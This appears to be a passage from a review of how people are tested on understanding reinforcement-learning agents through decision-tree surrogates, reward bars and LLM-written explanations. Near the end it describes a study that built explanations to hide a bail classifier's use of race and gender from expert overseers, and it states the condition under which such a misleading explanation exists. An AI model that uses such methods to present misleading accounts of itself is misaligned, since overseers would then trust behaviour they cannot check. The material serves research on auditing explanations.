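Many researchers consider a policy readable if a person can work out which action it chooses in a given state, a property called simulatability. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distinguish the effort of calculating one action from the effort of reading the whole policy. Calculating one action can take little effort even for a deep decision tree. Because studies with people are expensive, they measured how long a computer takes to run each policy and how much memory its code takes up.

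Qian and Zhao showed a decision tree and four situations from MsPacman to 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning, and asked them which action the tree would choose. For ReShap, Qian and colleagues used the same design with 50 participants. Both studies scored the answers against the tree's action, not the agent's.

This tests whether people can read the tree. Someone who reads the tree without mistakes predicts the agent exactly as well as the tree does. If the tree matches the agent in 80% of states and the reader gets the tree's action right in 90%, the reader may predict the agent correctly in only 70%, because the reader's mistakes can all fall in states where the tree matches the agent.

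Readers could also do the task without ever having seen Pacman, because the trees use 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. In one ReShap question, feature 12 is 6,892.513, feature 4 is 765.015 and feature 2 is 6,187.522. Using the tree from Qian and Zhao's paper, the reader checks that these values are at most 14,173.283, 2,304.729 and 6,694.608 respectively, and arrives at action 7. The reader does not learn from this whether the agent was chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost.

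The ReShap questions also seem to be about the wrong tree. They mention features 2, 4 and 12, which fit the tree in the earlier paper, but not feature 13, which is where the tree printed in the ReShap paper begins. The answers may therefore provide no information about the trees that ReShap produces. Neither paper describes a comparison group that worked without a tree, so even perfect answers would not show that the tree improved anyone's understanding.

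*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* tested how well people could predict the agent's own actions. Its method gives a language model the rules on the branch that a surrogate tree follows in the current state, and the model uses them to explain the action. Participants predicted the agent's next actions more accurately when they had these explanations, and found them as helpful as explanations by a human expert. However, they struggled to notice invented facts in the explanations. A language model can therefore add errors to those of the tree, and readers may not notice them.

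Some explanations do not help people predict what an agent will do. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) compared plain screenshots of a Pacman agent with maps that highlight the objects affecting its decisions. People predicted the agent's behavior equally well with either.

### Splitting predicted reward by type

An action value shows how much reward an agent expects, but not what the reward is for. Reward decomposition addresses this by dividing the reward into types, such as points for speed and points for keeping to the right lane. The agent learns a separate action value for each type c, and chooses the action with the highest total:

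Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The parts add up to the ordinary action value if they all predict rewards under the same policy. Researchers show the parts to readers as a bar chart. The table gives an invented example with two driving agents.

| Agent and action | Changing lanes | Speed | Right lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, move right | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| First agent, speed up | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
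| Second agent, move right | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Second agent, speed up | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

A surrogate with values of 9 and 8 would perfectly match either agent's actions, rankings and values in this state. Only the separate parts of the agents' values show that the first agent moves right mainly to get the reward for changing lanes, and the second mainly to get the reward for being in the right lane.

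The studies that tested such bars on people drew them from the agent's own value estimates, not from a surrogate's. Their results therefore show what readers can gain from value information that has no copying error.

### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on 124 people who had not studied AI. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four quarters of the map at each of 14 decision points. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage.

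One group saw only the game and the score. Another also saw heat maps of the inputs that mattered to the agent, a third saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. At each decision point, participants predicted the agent's move before seeing the move and its explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

The group that saw both heat maps and bars gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who had seen bars with everyone who had not, and found a significant difference (p = 0.012). The evidence for heat maps was weaker (p = 0.086). These figures may slightly overstate the certainty, because the researchers assigned explanations to whole sessions, not to individuals. The scoring may also have favoured the bars. Each of four basic ideas earned a quarter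 of the marks, and one was that the agent aims to maximise its score, which a chart of predicted points makes fairly obvious.

Only readers of the bars noticed a flaw in the agent's values, which predicted heavy penalties for damaging allies even for many actions that attacked enemies. The agent had learned these values while it was still exploring with random moves, some of which hit allies. The random moves stopped after training, but the predictions remained. Since the trained agent apparently never attacked an ally when it had another option, even a perfect copy of its actions would not have revealed the flaw.

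Eight people pointed out the flaw. All eight had seen the bars, but they were only about one in eight of the people who saw them. The flaw was a wrong forecast, not a wrong goal, and a reader who took the bars literally might have expected attacks on allies that never happened.

The explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent's moves. No group was best throughout, and predictions showed no sign of improving with practice. At two decision points where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing. At three others, people who saw both heat maps and bars did worst, and those who saw neither did best. Some participants who saw both tried to take everything into account, while one who saw neither correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health.

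### Identifying priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people directly what agents prioritised. They trained driving agents on different rewards. One earned 8 for being in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up, while another earned 1, 5 and 8 for the same things. They also trained three Pacman agents, which preferred ordinary pills, power pills and ghosts respectively.

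Participants saw examples of an agent's play, with or without reward bars. The examples came from states the agent often encountered or from a summary of important states. For the driving agents, a state counted as important if its best and worst actions differed greatly in value. VIPER samples similar states more often. In both games, the bars helped people identify the agent's priorities, and helped more than the summaries did. The summaries helped in Pacman, and combining them with bars helped further when an agent's preferences differed only slightly.

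The Pacman agents also show that reading the reward function is not enough to establish an agent's priorities. An ordinary pill was worth 1 point, a power pill 5 and a ghost between 20 and 160. Yet an agent trained on these rewards concentrated on ordinary pills, because the maze contains so many of them. Septon and colleagues therefore established each Pacman agent's priorities by examining its play and its action values. This may have made the test easier for people who were shown bars, since the bars display the same values that helped determine the correct answers.

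A surrogate's rules can also reveal an agent's priorities. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations* used hand-written agents, so the researchers knew what each one was trying to do. In a simulated rescue mission, one engineer explores every room before clearing any rubble, while another clears rubble as soon as it finds some. In some states both make the same move, but the first engineer's branch of the surrogate decision tree mostly checks for unexplored rooms, while the second's checks for rubble.

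An expert marked explanations that GPT-4 wrote for 20 such ambiguous states per strategy. The table shows how often they named the right strategy.

| Information given to GPT-4 | Explores first | Clears rubble first |
|---|---|---|
| Branch of the surrogate tree | 90% | 90% |
| Recorded states and actions | 0% | 60% |
| Nothing about the agent's behaviour | 0% | 70% |

The branch clearly helped GPT-4 recognise the explorer, although the explanations included its specific goal in only 35% of cases. The results do not show whether a person reading the same branch would do as well.

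All these agents pursued the priorities that the researchers had given them, and participants had to name a priority. An auditor has the harder task of noticing when an agent's priority differs from what its designers intended. Reward bars may not help much with that task, because they cover only the types of reward the designers defined. The coin-game agent was rewarded only for the coin, so its chart would have had one bar for the coin and none for reaching the wall.

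The games were also simple. Anderson and colleagues simplified theirs so that every participant would face the same decisions, and they warn that the results might not hold for complex strategy games.

### Trusting the agent

How much people like or trust an explanation is a poor guide to what they have learned from it. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people compared two kinds of summary of how a team of agents behaves. The newer kind helped them answer questions about how the agents coordinated, but their ratings showed little preference for it. The researchers suggest this is because people were more used to the older kind's flowchart layout. A study this small could also have missed a modest preference.

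In the SILVER and ReShap studies, participants answered the four questions and then rated their trust in the decision tree from 1 to 5. A high rating is a good result only if the tree is trustworthy, and it applies to the agent only if the tree copies the agent faithfully. To find out whether an explanation leads people to trust the right agents, researchers would have to include untrustworthy agents and check whether participants rate them lower.

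In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier for bail decisions whose rules used race and gender, then an explanation that closely matched its decisions without mentioning either. The algorithm that generated the explanation excluded features that readers would object to and favoured ones they would expect, such as previous time in jail and missed court dates, whether or not the model used them. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw this explanation than if they saw the model's real rules.

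Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can mislead in this way even if, unlike the fairwashed rule lists, it matches every answer. For example, if the people in the data with a certain postcode are exactly the members of one racial group, a rule about the postcode gives the same answers as a rule about race.

They also gave a condition under which a misleading explanation exists for an untrustworthy model:

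L + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

L is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model. ε_R is how often the best model without the banned features disagrees with the original model, and ε_A is the fidelity lost by also keeping those features out of the explanation. ε₊ is the most disagreement a reader will accept. If L is 3%, ε_R is 2% and ε_A is 1%, the left side is 8%, so a reader who insists on 90% fidelity (ε₊ = 10%) could still be fooled.

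The experiment involved a classifier and a deliberate attempt to deceive, but an agent's surrogate could mislead people by accident. The Pong agent, for example, follows the opponent's paddle, but a tree that follows the ball would look more sensible to a reader than one that follows the paddle.
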